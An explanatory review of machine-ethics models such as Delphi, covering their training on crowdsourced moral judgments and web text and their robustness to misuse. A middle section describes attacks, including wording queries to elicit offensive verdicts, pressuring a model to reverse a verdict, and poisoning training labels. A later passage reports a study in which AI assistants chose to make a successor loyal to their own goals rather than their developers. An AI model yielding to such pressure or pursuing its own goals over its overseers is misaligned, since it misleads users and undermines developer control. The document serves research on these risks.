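# Training machine-ethics models on crowdsourced moral judgments: data sources and robustness to misuse

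## What a machine-ethics model is and how it can be misused

A machine-ethics model is a computer system that takes a description of an action and outputs a moral verdict on it. Delphi, the best documented model of this kind, outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi in 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) presented it as a system for predicting people's ethical judgments about everyday situations.

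Machine ethics predates Delphi. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) described it as the effort to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. The paper's leading example was a driverless train that must take one of two tracks with people on both. Delphi only outputs words, as do the chatbots that millions of people now consult for advice, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026). A chatbot that answers a question about right and wrong is doing the same job as Delphi. It therefore matters whether users can push such a system into approving something vile or agreeing with whatever they already wanted to do. One proposed protection is to train the system on moral judgments collected from a large number of people.

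Here, a judgment is a moral assessment that a person gives and researchers use as data, while a verdict is the model's output. The two can have identical wording, such as "it's rude", and readers can easily mistake a verdict for a conclusion that somebody reached by thinking about the case.

### From a query to a verdict

Delphi is a language model, a program that computes which words are likely to continue or complete a given text. It breaks the query into small pieces, turns the pieces into numbers and passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic. About 11 billion settings, called weights, determine how strongly each number in one layer affects the numbers in the next. The result is a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The program writes out a likely piece and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Delphi contains no rule about fake news. Adding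 "spread fake news" to "helping a friend" changes the answer because it changes the numbers throughout the calculation.

Delphi accepts a bare situation ("driving a friend to the airport"), a statement ("women cannot be scientists") or a question, according to Jiang, Hwang and colleagues in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (the 2025 journal version). It returns a class and a short phrase. For a situation, the class is positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual). *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an outside study that probed Delphi through its public website, gives the codes for these classes as 1, −1 and 0. For a statement, the class is agreement or disagreement. The phrases cover more than strictly moral judgments. Throwing a ball is "okay", throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude". Jiang and colleagues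 included manners on purpose, citing psychologists who find no coherent line between manners and morals. Talat, Blix and colleagues were unconvinced in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), pointing out that Delphi marks drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad", although an allergy is a medical problem.

All of this depends on the weights, which training sets in stages. In pretraining, the program predicts hidden words in an enormous body of text, mostly copied from the web, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing for today's large models, and calls the result a base model. Nobody has marked what is right or wrong in the web text, though the people who wrote it praise some things and condemn others.

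Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen by the developers. In the kind discussed here, each example has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. For example, "yelling at a co-worker" might have the label "it's rude". Most labels for moral data have come from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Delphi learned its verdicts from the Commonsense Norm Bank (Norm Bank), which holds 1.7 million labelled examples.

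Talat and colleagues put the procedure into a formula. The data are N pairs (s, j), where s is a description and j is one person's judgment of it, and p(j | s) is the probability that the model assigns to that judgment. Training then presumably adjusts the weights to make the sum of log p(j | s) over all N pairs as large as possible. The sum is largest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 80 of 100 crowdworkers call an action rude and 20 call it okay, the model does best by giving "rude" a probability of 0.8. A good model of this kind therefore roughly reproduces a poll of the people who labelled its data, and Talat and colleagues warn against expecting more from it. Delphi also shows its user a single answer, so the user can't see that 20 crowdworkers disagreed.

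### Rules or examples

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Delphi among the early efforts to treat morality as a prediction problem and describes the method as bottom-up. The term goes back to *Artificial Morality* (2005), in which Allen, Smit and Wallach classified approaches to building morals into machines as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. Bottom-up systems learn from cases, while top-down systems derive their verdicts from stated principles, such as Kant's categorical imperative or the utilitarian instruction to maximise welfare. To condemn spreading fake news, a top-down system would need a principle against deceiving people and a way to recognise that fake news falls under it.

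*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* describes how stated rules make a machine's behaviour easier to predict and its decisions easier to inspect. Someone who wants to know why such a system condemned an action can look up the rule, whereas a model with 11 billion weights has nothing comparable to look up. In Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies described a further problem with learning morals from data. Machine learning needs so much data that some of it will be old, and old data carries the morals of its time, including those that most people have since abandoned.

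Moral rules are hard to write down for a computer. Allen and colleagues observed that philosophers' principles often yield incompatible recommendations or none at all, and that a computer applying a rule about consequences has no natural point at which to stop calculating, because an act's consequences continue without limit. Jiang and colleagues make a similar argument using the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings. Lying is wrong and so is hurting the people one loves, and no general formula determines which norm gives way. They add that the hand-written rule systems of early AI failed to handle the variety of real inputs, while systems that learn from examples have done well.

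Jiang and colleagues' other reason for working bottom-up was to limit the researchers' own influence. Whoever writes the rules must decide which principles deserve consideration, and using a large collection of other people's judgments reduces that role. It probably does so less than one might hope, because someone still has to choose the datasets, write the instructions to crowdworkers and decide what to do when they disagree. Jiang and colleagues concede that they could not avoid some value-laden choices. Allen and colleagues thought a developmental approach might be the most practicable one, but they noted that bringing up children does not reliably produce moral adults and asked why training should work better with machines.

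Jiang and colleagues modeled Delphi on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed collecting people's judgments on many cases and looking for the patterns behind them. Twenty years later he held that principles of justice must also correct those judgments, since a whole population can share a prejudice. Philosophers call this process of adjusting judgments and principles to fit each other reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi uses only the bottom-up part, learning from people's judgments. This leaves it exposed to errors its crowdworkers share. A system of explicit rules could also be manipulated, because rules apply to a description of the case, and the user writes that description.

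### What the judgments are added to

A model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments has almost always been trained on web text first, because short moral phrases, even 1.7 million of them, are a poor source for learning English or how the world works. Developers therefore don't normally have to choose between the two sources when trying to make a model safer.

Delphi was trained in stages. It began as T5, a language model that Google had pretrained on web text. Other researchers had fine-tuned T5 on Rainbow, a suite of tests of everyday common sense, and named the result UNICORN. Delphi's makers started from UNICORN because moral verdicts depend on ordinary facts. For example, a model can hardly condemn asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin if its training contained nothing about live wires. They then fine-tuned UNICORN on the moral judgments in Norm Bank. Every verdict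 that Delphi outputs therefore depends on the earlier web text as well as on those judgments.

The cleanest way to test what the added judgments change would be to fine-tune a copy of a base model on them and give both models the same queries. Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgments far more often than GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2020, but that comparison is less clean because the two models differ in size and pretraining as well as in moral data. Comparisons with present-day chatbots are even harder to interpret. Their developers reward outputs that human raters prefer, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, so a chatbot has usually learned from a good deal of human approval and disapproval before anyone trains it on a moral dataset.

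Researchers also disagree about what labels do to a model. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues called Norm Bank a "moral textbook" and argued that models trained on web text need explicit moral teaching. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect instead that a base model has already learned the relevant concepts and only needs help expressing them. Their method uses no human labels. It searches for the most coherent set of true-or-false answers to moral claims, as measured by the base model's own probabilities, then fine-tunes the model on those answers.

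The disagreement matters for preventing misuse. If a model learns its moral judgments from the labels, then more and better labels are the obvious defence. If the labels mostly bring out what the model had already learned from web text, then it may also retain the uglier things it learned there, and an unusual query might bring those out instead.

### Four kinds of misuse

NIST, the US standards agency, lists poisoning and misuse separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For a machine-ethics model, it is more useful to define misuse broadly and divide it into four kinds, because a defence against one kind may not work against another.

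The simplest form of misuse is wording a question to draw out an offensive verdict. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user types "performing genocide if it creates jobs", hoping the model will approve so they can share a screenshot. As is typical of such queries, it combines a benefit that people normally welcome with an act so monstrous that hardly anyone would think to ask crowdworkers about it. The training data may therefore include many judgments about creating jobs but almost none about the combination. Toxic output is text that insults or demeans people or endorses serious harm to them, and it need not contain any rude words. "It's okay" is toxic if the question was about genocide. A sincere question about a group's rights can expose the same weakness.

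A user can also pressure a model into changing its verdict without changing the case. Suppose a model outputs that reading a partner's private messages is wrong, and the user replies that this is naive and that everybody does it. The reply adds no facts about the partner or the messages, so if the model now approves, the user has obtained that answer through pressure. A chatbot user can keep up the pressure for many turns, but Delphi takes one query at a time, so any pressure has to be in the wording of the query.

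Robustness usually means how consistent a model's verdicts remain under changes that should not matter morally. Verdicts should still change when morally relevant details do. Delphi, for example, labels killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". A model that gave all three the same verdict would be of little use. Robustness is hard to measure because deciding which changes should matter is itself a moral decision.

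In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data before users query the resulting model. For example, a few people could sign up as crowdworkers and label every description of insulting immigrants as "it's okay". Unless the developers catch them, training treats those labels like all the others, and the model may later give bad verdicts to users who ask in good faith. Attackers can also publish web pages in the hope that they end up in pretraining data or, where developers turn users' queries into new training examples, submit queries themselves. A large crowd dilutes any one member's influence, but recruiting strangers online also lets attackers apply.

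People can misuse even a model that works as intended by citing its verdicts as moral authority. For example, a manager could type "firing an employee who is often ill", get "it's okay" and forward the answer to the staff as proof that the dismissal was right. Delphi's makers tried to prevent this by writing that it is "not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" for everyday decisions. Nautilus reported that the public demo also attached a notice to each answer saying that it was extrapolated from a survey of US crowdworkers and might be offensive. Talat and colleagues argue that a system that gives moral verdicts on any situation is telling people what to do, even if its makers claim only to describe opinion. They also object that nobody can hold a program to account for its verdict as they can a person. More training labels will not stop the manager, and could make the problem worse,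 because a model that agrees with most people most of the time is more persuasive to cite.

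## What language models learn about morality from web text

A program that predicts missing words must learn which words tend to occur together, and moral words occur with some actions far more often than with others. A model predicts the missing word in "she felt guilty because she had ___ her sister" more accurately if it gives "betrayed" a higher probability than "thanked". After billions of such predictions, the numbers the model computes for "betray" resemble those for "steal" in some respects, although nobody gave the model labels marking both actions as wrong.

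Google trained BERT, released in 2018, on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) had it complete sentences such as "Stealing is a ___ behaviour". Its most likely words for stealing were "criminal", "dangerous" and "risky". For greeting, they were "social", "desirable" and "polite", after the researchers excluded "common" as uninformative. For harming strangers, though, "normal" and "natural" came close behind "dangerous". Single words are hard to compare with people's opinions, so the researchers looked for a way to get a numerical score from BERT.

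### From sentences to a moral direction

Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt published a first version of their method in 2019. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes, one list per sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the sentences are. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

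Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, put each action into ten questions, such as "Should I kill people?" and "Is it okay to kill people?". They compared the embedding of each question, q, with the embeddings of a "yes" answer, a, and a "no" answer, b:

score = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

The action's final score is the average over the ten questions. "Kill time" scored 0.009 and "kill people" −0.047. Across 100 verbs, the scores had a correlation of 0.73 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is none) with an older measure of how close each verb lay to lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Both measures come from text, so this correlation is not evidence that the scores match people's judgments.

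The 2021 paper replaced the "yes" and "no" answers with a single direction and compared the results with human ratings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose 54 verbs, some plainly good (smile, compliment), some plainly bad (murder, brutalise) and some neutral (go, become).
2. Put each verb into the question templates, compute the embeddings with a version of BERT adapted to whole sentences, and average them for each verb.
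3. Find the direction along which the 54 averages differ most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. Murder lay near one end of this line and smiling near the other, so the researchers called it the moral direction, m.
4. Project any new phrase onto that line. If u is the phrase's embedding, the score is u · m, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Dividing by the largest score in absolute terms, which belonged to "killing people", puts everything between −1 and 1.

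For comparison, 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 Mechanical Turk workers from ten countries answered the same questions with yes or no. The researchers rescaled the share of yes answers to the same −1 to 1 range. BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online workers'. The direction also picked the more acceptable of two similar sentences in 84% of 966 pairs from an existing test, compared with 50% for guessing. One pair contrasted shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person.

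| Action | BERT's score | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

These are impressive results for a model trained without moral labels, but a correlation of 0.79 still allows large errors on individual actions. BERT rated eating meat about as bad as stealing and helping old people as nearly neutral. The two groups of people also disagreed about meat and guns, so no single score for either topic could have matched both groups.

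The method also depends on the choice of verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues used random verbs, the resulting direction correlated at best moderately with people's answers. Even with the chosen verbs, the direction accounted for only about 26% of the variation among the embeddings. The choice of verbs therefore introduced some human judgment, since it was based on lists of positive and negative words that psychologists had compiled.

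A more serious worry is that the direction may partly measure how pleasant a phrase sounds. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), an earlier paper in this line of work, lists "rot", "stink" and "suppurate" among its automatically extracted "don'ts", next to "murder" and "torture". It checked the list against a dictionary of positive and negative words, which can confirm that the verbs are unpleasant but is weak evidence that they are immoral. In the 2020 question-and-answer version, adding pleasant words could turn a negative score positive. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored +0.019, even though the adjectives describe the victims and, if anything, make the act worse. That version also gave "torture prisoners" a slightly positive score and rated eating animal products below killing people.

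The moral scores change with the training text. When Schramowski and colleagues retrained their sentence encoder on religious books and national constitutions, "go to church" ranked 11th among the actions they tested, compared with 57th after retraining on 19th-century books. But when they retrained it on books from 1510 to 1699, "torture my friend" ranked among the five best actions, which is more likely to be noise than a reflection of the period's morals.

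Newer work gives better evidence that models learn more than the tone of words from prediction alone. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, examined checkpoints from the first 36,000 pretraining steps of the open model OLMo-2 1B. After 1,000 steps, a simple classifier given only the model's internal activations could tell "she betrayed the woman" from "she greeted the woman." Between steps 2,000 and 9,000, it became possible to separate harder pairs that used milder words and depended on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him.

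To check that the classifier wasn't just memorising words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost no key words with the others. With the finished model, the classifier was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for one that only counted words. Tone may still explain some of this success, because "humiliate" is a more negative word than "protect". Tone can explain less of the success on pairs about freeing an innocent or a guilty prisoner, where the classifier did almost as well.

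Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five directions instead of one: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which some psychologists regard as the foundations of morality. They used seven base models with 7 to 70 billion weights and tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five directions were present in all seven models, though the separation was weak in places. Later training strengthened some directions and weakened others but created none. Shifting a model's internal numbers along a direction also changed its answers to a moral questionnaire, so the model evidently uses this information. These findings support Alizadeh and colleagues' suspicion that a base model learns the relevant concepts before anyone shows it a moral label.

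### Why the same text yields toxic output

A language model trained on web text learns which actions people condemn, but it also learns how people insult and abuse each other, because both help it predict the next word.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how easily language models produce toxic text. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from a large collection of web pages linked on Reddit and cut each in half. Five models of the time, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, then continued each first half 25 times. An automatic tool called Perspective API scored every text for the probability that readers would find it rude or disrespectful, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

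In 25 attempts per opening, the models produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% to 60% of harmless openings, depending on the model, and for 82% to 90% of toxic ones. The rate for any single attempt is much lower. If all openings were equally risky, a rate of just under 3% per attempt would produce a toxic continuation for 50% of them within 25 attempts. That is still a lot for a system with many users, particularly if some of them keep trying until they get a toxic continuation.

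The researchers also found that about 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's web training corpus were toxic by the same measure, although OpenAI had blocked some offensive Reddit communities when collecting it. In an open imitation of that corpus, 2.1% of the documents were toxic. At least 4,000 of GPT-2's documents had appeared in a white-nationalist forum that Reddit later banned.

Gehman and colleagues found that further training on non-toxic documents reduced GPT-2's toxic output but did not eliminate it. The training cut the share of non-toxic prompts that led to toxic text from 48% to 23%, while blocking a list of swearwords cut it only to 43%. For toxic prompts, the training cut the share from 88% to 59%.

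Schramowski and colleagues later used the moral direction on the same test. As GPT-2 generated each sentence, they removed candidate words that would have pushed the sentence's score below zero. With ten attempts per opening, toxic continuations of harmless openings fell from 29% to 7%. The information about people's disapproval that BERT had learned from books and Wikipedia was thus good enough to restrain GPT-2's output. GPT-2 had presumably learned much of the same information, but that alone had not restrained its output in the same way.

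Perspective API overrates the toxicity of African American English and of sentences such as "I'm a gay man", and it relies heavily on individual words. It would also be little use for checking a machine-ethics model, because the answer "it's okay" looks harmless whatever the question was.

### Changing the pretraining text

As a remedy, developers remove some harmful text before pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new language model's training data, and leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future work. Public information about filtering is limited. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), several leading developers had mentioned filtering without saying precisely what they removed or how they checked the result, and the open studies of toxicity filtering used models with fewer than 2 billion weights.

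Filtering can also remove useful text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that it made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it. One reason may be that filters do not reliably distinguish harmful text from text about harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) trained a filter to make this distinction, but most of the pages it wrongly flagged were still reports of harmful events. Such pages often explain what was wrong with a crime or a massacre, so a filter that removes them also removes the condemnation.

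In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared removing harmful text with explaining it. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of web text, then gave them all the same safety training. Next, they trained the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training tends to weaken the effects of safety training. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

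| Pretraining text | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With harmful pages rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| With dialogues refusing harmful requests as well | 25.1% |
| With "moral education" articles as well | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages gave worse results than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think the model had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it, but a narrower selection of pages also differs in other ways that could explain the result. A language model produced the moral education articles by turning the refusals into web-style texts about why the requests were wrong. Maini and colleagues credit these articles with the largest gain, but in their figures the articles lowered compliance with harmful requests by 5.1 percentage points, while the refusals lowered it by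 8.5. Each ingredient was added to the previous ones, so the effect of moral explanation alone is unknown. These results also concern refusing to help with a crime, which is a different task from judging one.

Other experiments on rewriting had conflicting results. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used very small models and a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences clearly reduced the models' social bias, while deleting the same number of harmless ones did not have the same effect. Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences barely helped, possibly because the rewriter introduced its own biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic text substantially reduced toxic output with only a slight loss of writing quality. The three studies measured compliance, bias and toxicity respectively, and a change to the text that improves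 one may not improve the others.

The form of moral text may matter too. Reblitz-Richardson further trained an early version of OLMo-2 1B on either fables, repetitive statements like "stealing is wrong", or Darwin's writings. The classifier separated moral from neutral sentences equally well in all three cases. But after training on the repetitive statements, it took less random noise in the model's internal numbers to ruin the classifier's accuracy. The difference was small after correcting for the scale of those numbers. If it holds up in larger models, it would be a reason to doubt that short moral statements are the best training text.

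*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that adding toxic text to a model's training data can make its toxicity easier to reduce later. The researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the same 20 billion or so tokens (pieces of words) of cleaned web text. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, up to 25% of the mixture. Before any correction, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 for toxicity on a 100-point scale, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. The researchers then identified directions associated with toxicity in both models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and shifted the activations away from them as the models wrote. Even a weak correction lowered the 4chan model's score to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the clean model.

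The study's explanation is that a model which has seen little toxic text stores toxicity mixed up with other concepts, so a correction can't target it precisely, and that more examples make the concept easier to isolate. The advantage shrank again above 10%, and it depended on the method of correction. Training on people's preferences between answers produced a large gap (27.5 against 38.9), while ordinary fine-tuning on good examples produced hardly any (37.6 against 39.3). Ordinary fine-tuning is the closest to Delphi's training, so the study gives little reason to add abuse to the pretraining text of a machine-ethics model. The strongest correction also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and without any correction the extra toxic text only did harm.

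### Which voice to follow

Pretraining teaches a model to write like many different people. The same web contains a racist forum post, a newspaper's report on the forum and a philosopher's essay on racism, and a good predictor must be able to continue all three. Its output therefore depends heavily on the text it is given. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompt. Gehman and colleagues found no such pattern in the human continuations in the RealToxicityPrompts data, where toxicity was usually confined to one half of a sentence.

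Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) show in *Alignment Pretraining* how training text can shape a model's behavior as an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens and asked them, as AI assistants, to choose between an acceptable and a dangerous action. In one case, the assistant had to choose whether to make a successor system loyal to its developers or to the assistant's own goals. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the dangerous action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%, while adding documents in which they behave badly raised it to 51%. On questions that the documents had not covered, the good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

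The benefit survived later safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After this training, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that such exposure can make correction easier. It isn't clear when developers should add good examples. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that the changes it tested worked best when introduced at the start or a fifth of the way through.

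Web text thus supplies broad moral knowledge, including what people condemn, how context changes their judgments and which kinds of moral concern they distinguish, but no consistent rule about whose view to adopt when a user asks whether something is wrong. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it equally for accurately imitating a bigot or a critic of bigotry, and anyone can add another view to the web by publishing a page. GPT-3's web text contained plenty of moral disagreement, yet the model matched crowdworkers' judgments far less often than Delphi did. Missing knowledge may explain some of that gap, but some of it probably arose because nothing in GPT-3's pretraining taught it to imitate crowdworkers in particular.

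## How crowdsourced moral judgments become training data

Delphi was trained on the Norm Bank, which, unlike web text, pairs each query with an answer to imitate. The answers come from five existing datasets (Social Chemistry, Moral Stories, Social Bias Frames, ETHICS and Scruples), which were combined and rewritten in a common question-and-answer format.

### Who wrote the situations and who judged them

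The paid workers behind these datasets had quite different tasks, and some of them never gave a moral judgment at all.

| Dataset | Examples in the Norm Bank | Who wrote the situations | What the paid workers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | Reddit users, story writers, an advice column | Wrote rules about the situations and rated the actions in them |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Paid workers | Wrote one action that follows a given rule and one that breaks it |
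| Scruples | 28,296 | Reddit users | Chose the less ethical of two actions |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | Social media users | Marked posts as offensive or lewd |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Paid workers | Marked actions as acceptable or not |

The counts come from Jiang and colleagues and refer to examples after conversion. Social Chemistry supplies 87% of the examples. The rules in Moral Stories also come from Social Chemistry, so about 95% of the Norm Bank goes back to that one project.

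Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations for *Social Chemistry 101*. They took 62,000 from the titles of Reddit posts, about half from a confessions forum and half from "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Another 30,000 came from a collection of short everyday stories and 12,000 from the advice column Dear Abby.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then wrote one to five "rules of thumb" for each situation. Each rule joins a judgment to an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". The instructions asked for rules that would teach a five-year-old how to behave and that applied beyond the situation at hand. A rule about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother was too specific, but a rule against being selfish was suitable. Workers also rated each action, for example on how good or bad it was, whether it was legal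 and how much social pressure people felt about it.

The workers wrote general rules rather than voting on whether a particular Reddit user had behaved badly. For "punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list four rules: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. Two of these are about the friend's behavior, and none settles whether this punch was wrong.

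Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, trace the descriptions of situations in all five of Delphi's datasets at least partly to Reddit, but the judgments to workers on Mechanical Turk. However, Delphi's makers used only the short ETHICS scenarios, which workers had written, and left out the long ones from Reddit. Reddit mainly influenced the choice of topics. The Norm Bank has a great deal about roommates, weddings and former partners because people quarrel about them online.

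The moral labels in Social Chemistry came from workers' own judgments, but those in two of the smaller datasets came from a conversion rule. For Moral Stories, workers received a moral rule and invented a character, an aim, an action that follows the rule and an action that breaks it. Jiang and colleagues labelled the actions that follow the rule good and those that break it bad, so nobody had to judge the actions themselves.

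For Social Bias Frames, workers had said whether a social media post was offensive, whether it had sexual content and which group it targeted. Jiang and colleagues turned each post into an action, such as "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women", and labelled it bad if the post was offensive or lewd. Telling a dirty joke that a worker found lewd but harmless would therefore have become an example of a bad action. Jiang and colleagues included this dataset specifically to counter racism and sexism. It makes up 1.7% of the Norm Bank's examples and is the part most directly relevant to offensive verdicts.

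ETHICS, which is also used to test models, contains only clear-cut cases. Its creators avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Scruples supplied pairs of actions for a mode in which Delphi picked the more acceptable one. The public demo later dropped that mode, and Jiang and colleagues now say that Delphi is not intended for comparing actions. The pairs still count towards the 1.7 million.

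### From one rule of thumb to six examples

One worker's rule was that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason. The situation behind it concerned someone annoyed by a spontaneous change of plans. As part of the rating task, a worker had already separated the action from the judgment. Jiang and colleagues used the action as the query and the judgment as the text answer. The class (positive, discretionary or negative) came from the rating of how good or bad the action was. They then used templates to produce more versions:

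| Form | Query | Text answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Change plans if there's a good reason | It's okay |
| Question | Can I change plans if there's a good reason? | It's okay |
| Action with situation | The action, followed by "when getting pissed with spontaneous change of plans" | It's okay |
| Question with situation | A question about the action, followed by "given" and the situation | It's okay |
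| Statement | It's okay to change plans if there's a good reason | Yes, it's okay |
| Reversed statement | It's wrong to change plans if there's a good reason | No, it's okay |

The last two rows apply a pattern from Jiang and colleagues to this rule. Their own example uses a rule about turning down trips. Moral Stories also has versions that add the character's intention. In one, Mike hits heavy bags at a boxing gym because he failed a test and wants to release his frustration.

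The totals fit this pattern. Social Chemistry accounts for 971,620 examples in the first four forms and 477,514 in the last two, or roughly 240,000 rules with six examples each. Dividing the other datasets' totals by their number of forms, and leaving out the Scruples pairs, gives an overall estimate of about 290,000 separately labelled actions for 1.64 million examples. The extra versions prepare Delphi for different forms of query but add no moral opinions, so the figure of 1.7 million judgments overstates how much the crowd contributed.

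Attaching the situation also has a drawback, because the instructions asked workers for rules that hold in general. In the example of the punched friend, the template would combine "injuring a person" with the theft and keep the answer "it's unacceptable", as if the worker had considered whether the theft excused the punch.

Jiang and colleagues reversed statements using partly automatic rules that swap the judgment for an opposite one. For example, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" becomes "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". No worker judged the reversed version, but this is usually harmless, because a person who calls something kind will rarely also call it rude.

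The change in what the label means is more questionable. For statements, Delphi's task is to predict whether society in general agrees, but the evidence is typically a rule that one worker wrote. Forbes and colleagues also asked workers how many people would probably agree with each rule. This rating might have helped to identify eccentric rules, but Jiang and colleagues do not list it among the fields they used.

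The developers also deliberately varied verb forms, punctuation and capital letters, so "eating pizza" might also appear as "ate pizza" or "eat pizza". Without such variation, a model can pick up accidental patterns, for instance that queries ending in a full stop are more often about bad actions. If the punctuation varies while the label stays the same, punctuation no longer helps the model predict the label. This method covers only the kinds of variation that the developers generate. For example, changing "killing" to "killed" does not teach a model that "putting an end to" someone can describe the same act.

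### What a majority vote does to disagreement

Many annotation projects ask several people about each item and keep the most common answer. Suppose that a share p of the population judges an act wrong and that three randomly chosen people vote on it. All three vote "wrong" with probability p³. Exactly two do so with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three can be the dissenter. The probability that the stored label is "wrong" is therefore:

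3p²(1 − p) + p³

If 60% of people judge the act wrong, the probability that at least two of three randomly chosen annotators will do so is 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648. The majority label is therefore "wrong" about 65% of the time and "not wrong" about 35%. Either way, a contested question looks unanimous in the training data.

Asking more people makes the label less random. If 60% of people would judge an act wrong, the majority label is "wrong" about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 93% of the time with 51. But the label still doesn't show that 40% of people disagree.

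Talat and colleagues use a contest to guess the weight of an ox to explain when pooling answers makes sense. The average guess came very close to the truth. The ox had one true weight, so guesses that were too high could cancel out guesses that were too low. On a moral question, though, a person who disagrees with the majority may not be mistaken.

Delphi's training data, the Norm Bank, kept the judgments from its source datasets unchanged, and a vote among three workers was part of Delphi's evaluation, according to the revised paper by Jiang and colleagues. Talat and colleagues, however, wrote in their 2021 preprint that this vote determined the Norm Bank's labels. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry, one of the source datasets, had only one annotator.

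A single person's label depends more on chance than a majority vote of three, but across many similar cases, single labels can preserve more of the disagreement. If 100 workers each label a slightly different case of reading a partner's messages, and 60% of people think this is wrong, about 40 of the labels will be "okay", and a model trained on them can learn that opinions differ. If each label were instead decided by a majority vote, about 35 would be "okay" with three voters per case, and only about 7 with 51 voters.

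Forbes and colleagues had 50 annotators judge each of 400 rules, a small part of their data. Galarnyk and colleagues analysed these annotators' estimates of what share of people would agree with each rule, on a scale from under 1% to over 90%. They measured the consistency of the estimates with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got −0.032.

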